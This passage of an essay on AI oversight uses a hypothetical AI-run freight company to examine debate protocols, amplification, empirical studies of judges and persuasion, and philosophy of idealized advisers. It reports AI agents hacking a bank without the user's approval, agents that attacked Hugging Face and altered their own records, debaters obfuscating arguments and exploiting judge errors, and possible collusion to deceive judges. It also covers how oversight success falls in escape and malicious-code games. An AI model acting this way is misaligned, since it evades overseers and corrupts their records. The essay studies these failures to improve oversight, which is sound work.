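In the discussion below Dai's post, Christiano also distinguished between misunderstanding people and resisting their correction. Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank, not realizing that its user would object. Christiano regarded this as a failure of competence that a capable system would probably avoid. He mainly wanted to guarantee that the system would never hide the hack or try to stop its user from objecting, because people could then correct its other mistakes.

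That is a reasonable goal for someone building an AI, but it doesn't make the tree a good stand-in for the fully informed owner. The owner wants to know whether they would endorse the withdrawal, and a tree that misunderstands them gives the wrong answer even if it would accept correction. The owner could correct it only if they already knew the right answer or had some other reason to doubt the one they got.

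Christiano himself warned that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". In one of his examples, agents in the tree ask what the user wants, get a description, and then ask which behavior is best according to that description. Both questions look harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues an imperfect description as far as it can. If the first answer is that the freight owner wants profit and reliable service, the second answer may well be to leave the valley.

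### Can pieces of ordinary thought make superior thought?

Yudkowsky's doubts, also from 2018, were more basic. He asked Christiano to imagine people who live for a single day, know arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by evening. He didn't see how any number of them, passing messages to one another, could invent Hessian-free optimization, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some more intelligent program. Hessian-free optimization is an advanced technique for training neural networks, and it is hard to explain to someone who doesn't know calculus.

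In that case their good intentions wouldn't help, because people who operate the parts of a machine can't make it behave decently if none of them knows what it is doing. Yudkowsky called this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and compared the people in it to Searle's man with the rulebook, who writes Chinese but can't use it to order the food he likes.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that a system becomes harmful when something in it searches hard for results that nobody intended. He planned to start with weak agents that don't do this, and to combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing this kind of search. He also expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. He thought his remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far thinking can be divided, and he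 proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed.

Thousands of agents combined their work to get the Navier–Stokes proof, but it is not such a test. Each agent wrote nearly 10 million words on average, far more than a person could think through in a day, and the agents were already strong mathematicians.

For the freight owner, the dispute matters most when the agents' reasons depend on concepts that take time to learn. The owner would need a few months of working with the route score to understand what a score of 31 means, and each copy has only half an hour. The copies could check the score's arithmetic, test whether it predicted last year's losses and list the fifty things that go into it, and the owner could read a fair summary of their work. The owner might then understand why the agents left the valley, or might only have good grounds for believing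 that some copies had checked. That depends on how much of what the owner would learn in those months can be explained in 3,000 words.

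## Can a judge who does not comprehend still reach the right verdict?

The freight owner may never understand a route score of 31 the way the agents do. But people can reach correct verdicts on things they don't understand if someone arranges the questions well. Computer scientists have studied such arrangements since the 1980s. Their results underlie debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

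In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a strong prover without having to trust the answers. The standard illustration is a color-blind man with two balls that look identical to him. A friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who sees the colors always answers correctly, but one who is bluffing has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the balls differ, though he still can't see the difference.

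In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that this kind of questioning can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. The verifier's running time is limited in the same way, which is what "polynomial-time" means. Most computer scientists believe that a polynomial-time machine working alone can solve far fewer problems.

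Shamir's theorem applies to problems with exact mathematical definitions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem no longer holds in general if the computation has to query a black box, and a person's judgment is a black box in this sense. The paper gets around this by making two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead looks for protocols of this kind that need only one prover.

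### A debate over 40,000 contracts

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them compete to convince a person. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, someone asks where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches something the person can settle, so neither side has to list everything there is to say about the two places. If both sides always chose their best reply, the result is also evidence about the lines of argument they didn't pursue.

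All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that as a claim to test in each setting.

For some questions, the honest side's advantage is easy to see. Suppose one system tells the freight owner that the 40,000 contracts bring in $200 million a year, and a challenger disputes the total. The first system must then give a subtotal for each half of the contracts, say $90 million and $110 million, and the owner checks that these add up to $200 million. If they do and the total is false, at least one subtotal must also be false. The challenger names that half, and the first system has to split it again. After at most 16 rounds, only one contract is in dispute. The first system has said it brings in $9,000 a year, but the owner reads it and finds that the figure is $4,000.

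The owner has done 16 additions and read one contract, which takes minutes. If the total had been true, the first system could have given true subtotals throughout, and every path the challenger chose would have ended at a contract with the stated value. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to settle how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), any problem that debate can decide can be decided with a number of checks by the judge that grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size.

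Longer debates can settle harder questions. Let *H(q)* be the verdict of a polynomial-time judge on a question *q*. A judge working alone can answer only fairly easy questions. If one system may present a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can also settle whether any *x* exists that makes *H(q, x)* true, and questions of this type form the class NP. A second system can then reply with *y*, which gives

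∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts". "Some town has lost all its trucks" is a claim of this form. The first system names a town, and the second has to produce a contract under which a truck still stops there. If it can't, the owner has learned something important about a town they may not have thought of for years.

If the number of turns can also grow as a fixed power of the length of the question, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, provided both debaters play optimally. Optimal play means always making the best possible move, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve this.

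Debate has an advantage over the tree of copies of the owner, because the copies all share the owner's blind spots. A challenger who wins whenever the owner disapproves has a strong reason to look for whatever would upset the owner most. The owner no longer has to think of making a table of towns, provided the challenger knows the owner well enough to guess that the towns matter.

But the halving procedure can't test whether the month's work was acceptable, because the owner may object to the whole without objecting to either half. The debaters first have to turn the objection into a claim someone can check, such as the one about a town without trucks.

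### When nobody can find the flaw

A challenger may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe running debates between people and finding that a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater says the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and cites a quick test that detects this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater denies it, picks some number *X*, and argues there is no factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without narrowing down where the factors lie, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If the debaters split the range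 again, the same thing happens.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the two arguments look so different. They worried more about the physics debates, which included questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports their answer, and repeats the process. After enough steps, a debater with a false answer has several substantial false claims to build on, none of which stands out.

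If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Honest arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest challenger can always claim that one contains a flaw without saying where. The judge therefore sees much the same exchange whether or not the argument is flawed.

The freight agents wouldn't need to intend this. Their case for leaving the valley might rest on thousands of small forecasts about fuel, drivers and customers. An agent that has worked with the route scores all month may be confident that the withdrawal will lose money, but be unable to show which forecast is wrong. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably 90% sure of many more things than they can prove step by step to a layperson. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few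 errors would not overturn it. They didn't think either kind of argument could justify many important decisions.

In a later method, the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, one system writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The honest side can always win with not much more computing than the task itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

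Human judgments vary, so the protocol also handles probabilities. In one example, a system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the other system objects, human raters review the study, and the first system wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%. This works well only if small changes in people's judgments have small effects on the conclusion. The claim that the owner would accept all 40,000 contracts doesn't meet that condition. If the chance of an objection to each contract rises from zero to one in 10,000, the chance that the owner accepts every one falls from 100% to about 2%.

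Because writing everything out takes a lot of work, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting questions but changes the challenger's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If she has hidden one flaw among ten subclaims and neither can find it, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, and Alice can't reliably show that he is wrong about any of them.

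The paper proves that an honest Alice can win in expectation against any Bob if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable. It also proves that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who on average prevents her from profiting, whether or not her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most do is stable with ρ = 4.

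For a claim that every one of *q* things is true, ρ is as large as *q*. "Every town still has a truck" is such a claim about 900 towns, so the protocol would offer no saving and might reject the claim even if it were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept such rejections for the sake of safety. The bound on Bob's extra computation also includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, which exceeds a billion when Alice makes ten subclaims at once, so each step needs to have few subclaims. The paper's first version made an error in defining stability that undermined the main theorem, and three of its authors corrected it in a 2026 revision.

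Both guarantees are about averages over many questions, which suits someone training an AI system. But the freight owner is judging only one month, and under the theorem the payoffs can still favor the wrong side in an individual debate.

### How well real judges do

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and software marked the genuine quotations. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers. In the same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, it did not consistently answer better with a debate than without one.

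In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people who lacked expertise but had no information hidden from them. They recruited 507 participants and chose topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

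Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, which was sometimes the false one, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly did better, but guessing would give 50%, and with around 90 judges in the debate group, 57.6% could still be due to chance. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. People who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right three times out of four, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

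These people spent a few minutes on a subject they had no stake in, and the freight owner would presumably try harder. But the owner also has far more to judge, and could hardly sit through a debate about every decision. AI models could judge most of the debates, but Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help weaker models. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

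If the debaters become much more capable while the judge stays the same, the judge may do worse. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with AI models on both sides in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. A "Guard" tries to catch or see through a "Houdini" in four games: a social deception game called Mafia, debate, finding hidden malicious code, and a simulated escape attempt. The researchers gave every model an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each role. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system under supervision were 400 points more capable than the first supervisor. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games out of eleven.

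The study allowed for intermediate models, each supervising the next, and used the number of steps that worked best. Even so, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape attempt. All four rates fell further with stronger systems. Debate did best because more capable judges were more accurate, at least on some sets of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

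Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from curves fitted to models that are now old, and no human took part. They also assumed that the debaters really oppose each other, although advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The figures are poor predictions for a human owner, but they give reason to doubt that a judge's success will keep up automatically as the agents improve.

### Truth or skill

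Judges may simply follow whoever argues better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI moved views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, mostly because it could supply more information, faster.

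A policy position can't be checked against a known correct answer, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the AI moved people toward the truth. The study of 507 participants gives some indication. People became no more accurate when one AI adviser argued alone, as you would expect if they were responding to its skill. They moved somewhat toward the truth when two copies of the same model argued against each other, so that neither had an advantage in skill. Khan and colleagues also found that making both debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

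That leaves cases in which the false side is easier to argue. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges true background beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss their verdicts in groups of identical models. In groups of three, judges who were alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who were alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge made the judge's verdicts on mathematics more accurate, but also taught the debaters to exploit its mistakes.

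The freight owner's monthly report resembles the single adviser, since one side prepares it and nobody argues against it. Adding an equally skilled challenger would be an obvious improvement. A limit on length would also help, because much of the AI's advantage seems to come from sheer quantity.

### What the Navier–Stokes proof settles

A program checked each step of the proof by OpenAI's agents, so no judge had to weigh arguments to decide whether it was correct. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that allows a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and verified it in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that people would once have needed about 133,000 hours to do this for a paper of the same difficulty and length (166 pages).

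So nobody had to read the agents' messages, or even find the proof readable, to trust the theorem. In August, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had their own Lean-checked proof about a related fluid problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Buckmaster calling the first AI-generated proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read".

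People still had to understand the statement of the theorem, but only that. Lean can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms, but Quanta Magazine notes that a human has to make sure it is the statement mathematicians had in mind. This takes some care with Navier–Stokes, because the agents proved versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, while popular accounts often describe a fluid that breaks down on its own. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the official problem allows such a force. The statement is short, so an expert can check it.

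The theorem is true whether or not OpenAI and its agents behaved well, so checking the Lean file doesn't settle how they behaved. OpenAI started the effort after hearing rumors that others had solved two famous problems. When it had a proof, it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a simultaneous release and access to all its prompts, and it has acknowledged that their result on the related problem came first. According to Popular AI, Buckmaster says he has no evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the drafts he had typed into its coding tool, though the company may train on what personal users enter unless they opt out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as being about whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished work.

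Debate could help with some questions about conduct, but only if the evidence is available. Irving and colleagues observe that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, debate could not usefully address Buckmaster's case unless the training records were revealed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had altered some of their own records, so a judge of their conduct would have had to rely on what remained.

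An agent's arguments in a debate are also part of its conduct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can be honest and follow the rules, yet still use the transcript to disclose information they shouldn't. For example, a freight agent could win an argument about prices by citing true figures from a customer's confidential contract. The owner would reach the right verdict, but the customer would still have grounds to object to the disclosure.

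A proof checker works well because mathematicians agreed in advance on what counts as a proof. The owner could get something similar by writing exact requirements, such as keeping at least one truck in every town, and having a program check them. For anything the owner hasn't thought to require, somebody has to judge whether the conduct was acceptable.

### Does a correct verdict count as endorsement?

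Suppose the freight company's debates work as well as the theorems allow, and the owner reaches the verdict that a fully informed owner would give. If that verdict is "no", the owner usually knows why: the challenger has named a town, and the other side has failed to find a truck. The owner understands enough of the month's work to object to a real problem, even without comprehending the whole.

If the verdict is "yes", the owner has heard the challenger's best objections and found none of them serious. The owner may have read only a dozen of the 40,000 contracts. They approve the rest because they are confident that a good challenger would have found anything worse, much as the color-blind man bases his belief about the balls on his friend's answers.

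That can be enough for a belief. The man knows that the balls differ, and mathematicians know that the theorem is true. Approval seems to require more. It would be odd to call a film magnificent after reading only the reviews, even if the reviews were excellent evidence. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people who accept a moral claim on someone else's word may know that it is true but still lack moral understanding, because they don't grasp the reasons for it. Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that people often take moral advice, and are often right to, especially when they distrust their own judgment. Both points seem to apply to the owner, who may be right to rely on the debate but still hasn't considered the agents' conduct and approved of it.

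The proposed test depends on what an idealized owner would endorse, so it may not need the actual owner's endorsement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras similarly describe their protocol as a way to show that a result came from a reasoning process "that the verifier would endorse". On this reading, the debate is a way to predict the idealized owner's verdict with little effort, and a reliable prediction would be valuable even if nobody alive comprehended the month's work.

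But a debate can correctly predict a person's verdict only if there is a verdict to predict. The doubly-efficient theorems apply only to work that a person could have verified by reading the entire written argument. The paper leaves open what to do about AI systems whose work has no such written form. To apply the theorems to the freight company's month as a whole, we have to assume that an owner with enough time could read it all and reach a verdict. If reading that much would turn the owner into someone else, even a perfect debate would predict only what that other person would think.

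## Does the enlarged principal still speak for the actual one?

Suppose the enlarged freight owner has whatever time, memory and concepts the job takes, comprehends the agents' whole month of work, and approves of it. The actual owner, who still has an ordinary mind and has just heard from the grocer, is furious. Somebody has to decide whether the trucks go back to the valley, and the enlarged owner's approval helps with that decision only if it is in some sense the actual owner's approval too.

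Philosophers have mostly argued about this when discussing full-information accounts of what is good for a person. Even those who doubted that a fully informed self was possible often assumed one for the sake of argument and asked why the actual person should care what it wanted.

### Why listen to an informed self?

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that an informed self's wishes have no authority over a person who has no reason to heed them, because a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A woman who freely points out her friends' faults, for example, may have an informed self with enough empathy to wish she would stop, but without that empathy herself, she may not care. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order black bottom pie even after learning that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

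People are often too tired or upset to be moved by good advice, so Rosati asked whether a person who was calm and had the information ordinarily available would care what her informed self wanted for her. Many freight owners would probably care what they would think after three months' leave with good tables. They might care much less about the opinion of a self that can hold 40,000 contracts in mind at once.

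Philosophers call Rosati's starting point internalism about a person's good. Sarch (2010) examined five arguments she gave for it and concluded that none succeeds. If so, something might be good for the owner even if the owner could never care about it. That would help a theory of well-being but not the test of AI organizations, which is meant to determine whether the agents followed this owner's direction. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. Even if this intuition is wrong about lives, it is hard to give up for an organization that acts on someone's behalf.

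Rosati also objected that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, although people may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among their motives. A selfish man who wishes he were generous already has a motive that his informed self can draw on. Beaulieu adds that the changes full information brings about are beneficial, which is harder to accept because it depends on who judges the benefit. The enlarged owner will approve of nearly any change that produced them, and if the actual owner has to judge instead, the authority comes from the actual owner.

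### Contempt and changed tastes

An informed self might care about the original in the wrong way. Sobel worried that it would see an ordinary life much as people now see life after a severe brain injury. Some people say they would rather be dead than live with such an injury, and a self used to far greater powers might feel the same about living as its original.

The freight owner's enlarged self could give a bad verdict without going nearly so far. It might find the whole matter petty, including the valley and the owner's attachment to it, and approve the withdrawal because nothing about it seemed worth further thought.

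Stipulating that the informed self is kind is an obvious fix, but it makes these accounts circular. Being kind to someone involves wanting what is good for them, and the accounts were supposed to explain what is good for someone. The circularity is less of a problem for an overseer, who wants a usable test rather than a definition.

Even a kind adviser may have different values. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they want. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all love it, but you can't know what it's like until you try, and afterward you would judge it by a vampire's tastes. Paul argued that having a first child is a similar choice. People can't make it by imagining each outcome and picking the one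 they would like best, but they can ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

Critics reply that people can look at how such choices turned out for others like them. That is sensible for some choices, such as those about sleep, but if every vampire is glad to be one, this may only show that becoming a vampire makes people glad they did.

Greatly enlarging a mind is probably transformative in Paul's sense. No owner has ever held 600 contracts in mind at once, so none can know whether they would still be fond of the valley afterward. If the enlarged owner is content with the new outlook, we learn about as little from that as from the vampires' contentment in Paul's example.

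Sometimes the values depend on the decision itself. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would prefer to be single if married, and married if single, so neither preference gives a stable standard. The freight owner could be in this position too, missing the valley if the trucks leave and resenting the losses if they stay. Even with full information, the owner could foresee all this and still not know which preference to satisfy.

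### Routes that end in different places

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its ideal world, where tiny mirrored machines bounce light around in complex patterns. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether the machines are conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, which he can easily see the good in, but galaxy Joe considers that a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, so he has to decide whether to trust that process.

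Another of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might regard it as brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterward that it had revealed a better way to live. It isn't clear whether a fully informed self should have read it. Two copies of a person could also read the same books in different orders and end up with different values. If there were an independent truth about what is valuable, one order might be better for finding it. On the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no such truth, so the facts don't favor either copy.

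The person's own attitudes may not settle which route is best, because people have conflicting attitudes about this too, and some would happily choose a route that ruined their judgment. Asking which route their idealized self would choose is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. The person's approval afterward isn't enough either, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing. There is also no natural place to stop, since if ten copies thinking for a thousand years are good, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years seem better.

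Carlsmith allows that many routes may converge, or at least agree on some things. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to fill the universe with helium, so pursuing that now would be a mistake. He treats idealized selves as advisers and decides for himself how much to trust each. He gives a lot of weight to an imaginary ghost of himself that can go anywhere and has endless patience but isn't much smarter than he is. As the imagined selves become stranger, he trusts them less, and following them becomes a choice about what to value rather than a way of finding out.

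Suppose one copy of the freight owner spends a year studying the accounts and then a year in the towns, and approves the withdrawal. Another does the same in the opposite order and condemns it, though both now know everything about the contracts. The actual owner can use these two well-informed opinions to decide, but the idealization won't have made the decision.

### The informed self as an adviser

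Railton's doubled "want" deals with some of these problems, because it relies on the informed self's advice and not on its own tastes. Michael Smith, who defended a similar view in the 1990s, explained why this matters with the case of a man who loses badly at squash and is so humiliated that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would not feel this anger, and would walk over and shake hands. But the actual man should not do the same, because once he got close he might well swing the racket. As an adviser, the rational self takes the man's temper into account and wants him to leave the court.

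An adviser who loves chocolate but knows that the woman at the table hates it can likewise recommend something other than the pie. The advice also doesn't have to match what the person already wants. Railton wanted to avoid a conception of a person's good that would be "intolerably alienating", and Sobel points out that people don't feel alienated when they ask locals where to eat and then want to go there. But in such cases the new information doesn't change people's tastes, and they still get to taste the food.

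The adviser model runs into a problem if the enlargement changes the owner's values. Suppose it replaces the freight owner's love of the valley with an admiration for efficient routes. The enlarged owner still knows all about the actual owner's love of the valley, but may regard it as a weakness to plan around, as the squash player's adviser regards his temper. The adviser model therefore works only once someone has decided which of the owner's attitudes the adviser should serve and which it may correct.

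Smith also thought that fully rational people would all give the same advice about the same circumstances. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, traces this to Smith's view that good deliberation makes a person's desires systematically justifiable, and denies that rational deliberation has to do so. Even if Smith were right, this convergence would be a problem for the freight test. If every adviser would give the same advice whoever owned the company, we might learn from it what the agents ought to do, but it couldn't show that the agents were following this particular owner.

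### When imagining the condition changes the question

The adviser model also helps avoid a logical mistake that Robert Shope named the conditional fallacy in 1978. Philosophers often explain a fact by what would happen under some condition, and sometimes overlook that the condition would change the fact. Suppose someone defines a quiet dog as one that would make no noise if you opened the door to check on it. By this definition, a dog that barks whenever anyone opens the door was never quiet, even if it has been silent all night.

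Theories that explain reasons through an idealized self can make the same mistake. A simple version would be:

A has a reason to do X if and only if A would want to do X if A were fully informed.

A thirsty man who thinks his glass of petrol is gin has a reason to find out what is in the glass. If he were fully informed, he would already know and would have no wish to find out. Robert Johnson illustrated this problem in 1999 with a man who believes he is James Bond. The man has an excellent reason to see a psychiatrist, but a fully rational version of him would not have that reason because he would have no delusion.

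The adviser model gets both cases right. The informed self knows about the petrol and wants the actual man to check, and the rational self wants the deluded man to see a psychiatrist. But many philosophers hold that a reason must be able to move the person who has it, and the man who thinks he is Bond can hardly act on the thought that he is deluded. The model avoids the fallacy by loosening the connection between the advice and the person, which raises Rosati's question again of why the person should listen.

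Kate Manne tried to keep the connection by having a wise and well-informed adviser talk with the person. On her view, people have a reason to do something only if such a conversation would leave them somewhat motivated to do it. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, argues that this brings back the conditional fallacy. Ms. Introvert is lonely and would benefit from calling an old friend, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking to the adviser she wouldn't want to call anyone. Mrs. Prideful can't bear to meet people who are far more rational than she is. Meeting the adviser depresses her so much that she no longer wants to eat when hungry, although she obviously still has a reason to eat. Railton's adviser avoids these cases because it never talks to the person.

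An overseer could easily commit the fallacy with the freight company. Suppose the agents never told the owner that they were leaving the valley. If the overseer asks whether a fully informed owner would mind, the omission may look harmless, because that owner would already know. But a fully informed owner would probably want the actual owner to have been told. They would probably also want the agents to ask the actual owner's permission, keep readable records, and leave time for objections. These protections exist because the actual owner is not fully informed, so an overseer who imagines a fully informed owner instead can easily overlook them.

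### Evidence or authority

An overseer could use the idealized owner's verdict in two ways. The overseer could treat it as evidence of what the actual owner's present values imply about conduct the owner has no time to examine. Or the overseer could treat it as authoritative, so that the idealized owner's approval itself makes the conduct acceptable and cannot be mistaken.

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone should correct wants if those wants are what make things good, which is a question about authority. He considered several reasons besides the one that applies to a watch. One is that idealized wants give more plausible results than actual ones, but he thought this was not enough to support a theory, because people could devise many theories that fit the same results. Another is that people trust their reactions more when they know more. Enoch thought this was because they believe, perhaps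 wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find. He made an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

Sobel argues that informed desires are for the option as it really is. He also doubts that anyone chose full information to get the results they wanted, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

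Sobel's article also discusses an alternative from Donald Hubin, who gives authority only to people's actual basic desires and uses information to find the means to satisfy them. This would be ideal for the freight company, because the owner's aims would stay fixed while a larger mind worked out what served them. Carlsmith explains why it may not be possible. If a machine had its goal written in one place, such as "maximize paperclips", engineers could increase its knowledge without changing the goal. They could also just read the goal, so they wouldn't need to idealize anything. But human values are mixed up with beliefs and habits, and often conflict. An owner who wants both a solvent company and trucks in the valley may never have decided how much money the valley is worth, and knowing every fact about the contracts wouldn't settle it.

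Dorsey argued in 2017 that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how many different roles it can play. He thinks a theory based on a person's attitudes must idealize them, but not in the way most such theories do. In a 2012 article, he had proposed relying on what people would judge good for them if their judgments about this were coherent and complete. That idealization puts in order what the person already thinks and doesn't require a much larger mind. The freight owner who approved every contract but objects to their combined effect has judgments that need this treatment. Most owners would find it easy to reconcile these judgments, because they would say they had approved the contracts without knowing the combined effect.

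If the overseer wants only evidence, Enoch's question has a simple answer. The verdict can be right or wrong about what the owner's present values imply, and better information should usually make it more accurate. Rosati's objection also becomes weaker, because people can use a weather forecast without caring what the forecaster wants. If the enlarged self despises ordinary life, the overseer can try to correct for that bias. When two routes lead to different verdicts, the overseer should be less confident in either.

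Changes in values, however, weaken the evidence more. Someone who gives the enlarged self authority can accept that it has new values and insist that these are the ones that count. But if its judgments are used as evidence of the owner's old values, its new ones may make them unreliable, however much it knows about the contracts. Even people whose values haven't changed are often wrong about what someone else would choose. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which relatives and other surrogates predicted which medical treatments a patient would want, and found that the predictions were right 68% of the time.

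The test of AI organizations still makes more sense if it treats the idealized owner's verdict as evidence of what the actual owner's present values imply. The actual owner set the company's aims, with the values they had at the time. If a changed self's approval were enough to make the conduct acceptable, the agents could ignore the furious owner on the telephone and still count as following the owner's direction. The drawback is that present values sometimes imply nothing definite, as with how much to give up to keep the valley. In those cases the idealized verdict isn't evidence of anything, and someone has to ask the owner to decide.

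### Four conditions for tracking

The idealized verdict is good evidence only if it depends on the actual owner's values, so that it would be different if they were relevantly different. Nobody can question an enlarged owner, but an overseer can check a proposed enlargement, or an AI system's prediction of its result, against four conditions. The actual owner should accept each step of the enlargement. The verdict should vary with the owner's values. Different routes to the information should lead to the same verdict. The reasons for the verdict should be explainable to the actual owner.

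Most owners would accept three months' leave with good tables. Many would agree to learn the agents' route score, although an honest adviser would warn them that people who think in scores may stop thinking about grocers. Longer sequences are more of a problem because the actual owner accepts only the first few steps, and enlarged versions of the owner accept the rest. Suppose concerns could be counted and each step removed 1% of those left. Each enlarged owner might find the next step trivial, but after 300 steps only about 5% of the original concerns would remain. To prevent this, the actual owner would have to accept every step in advance, based on a fair description of what it does to people. That rules out any step they can't understand, and therefore anything like galaxy Joe.

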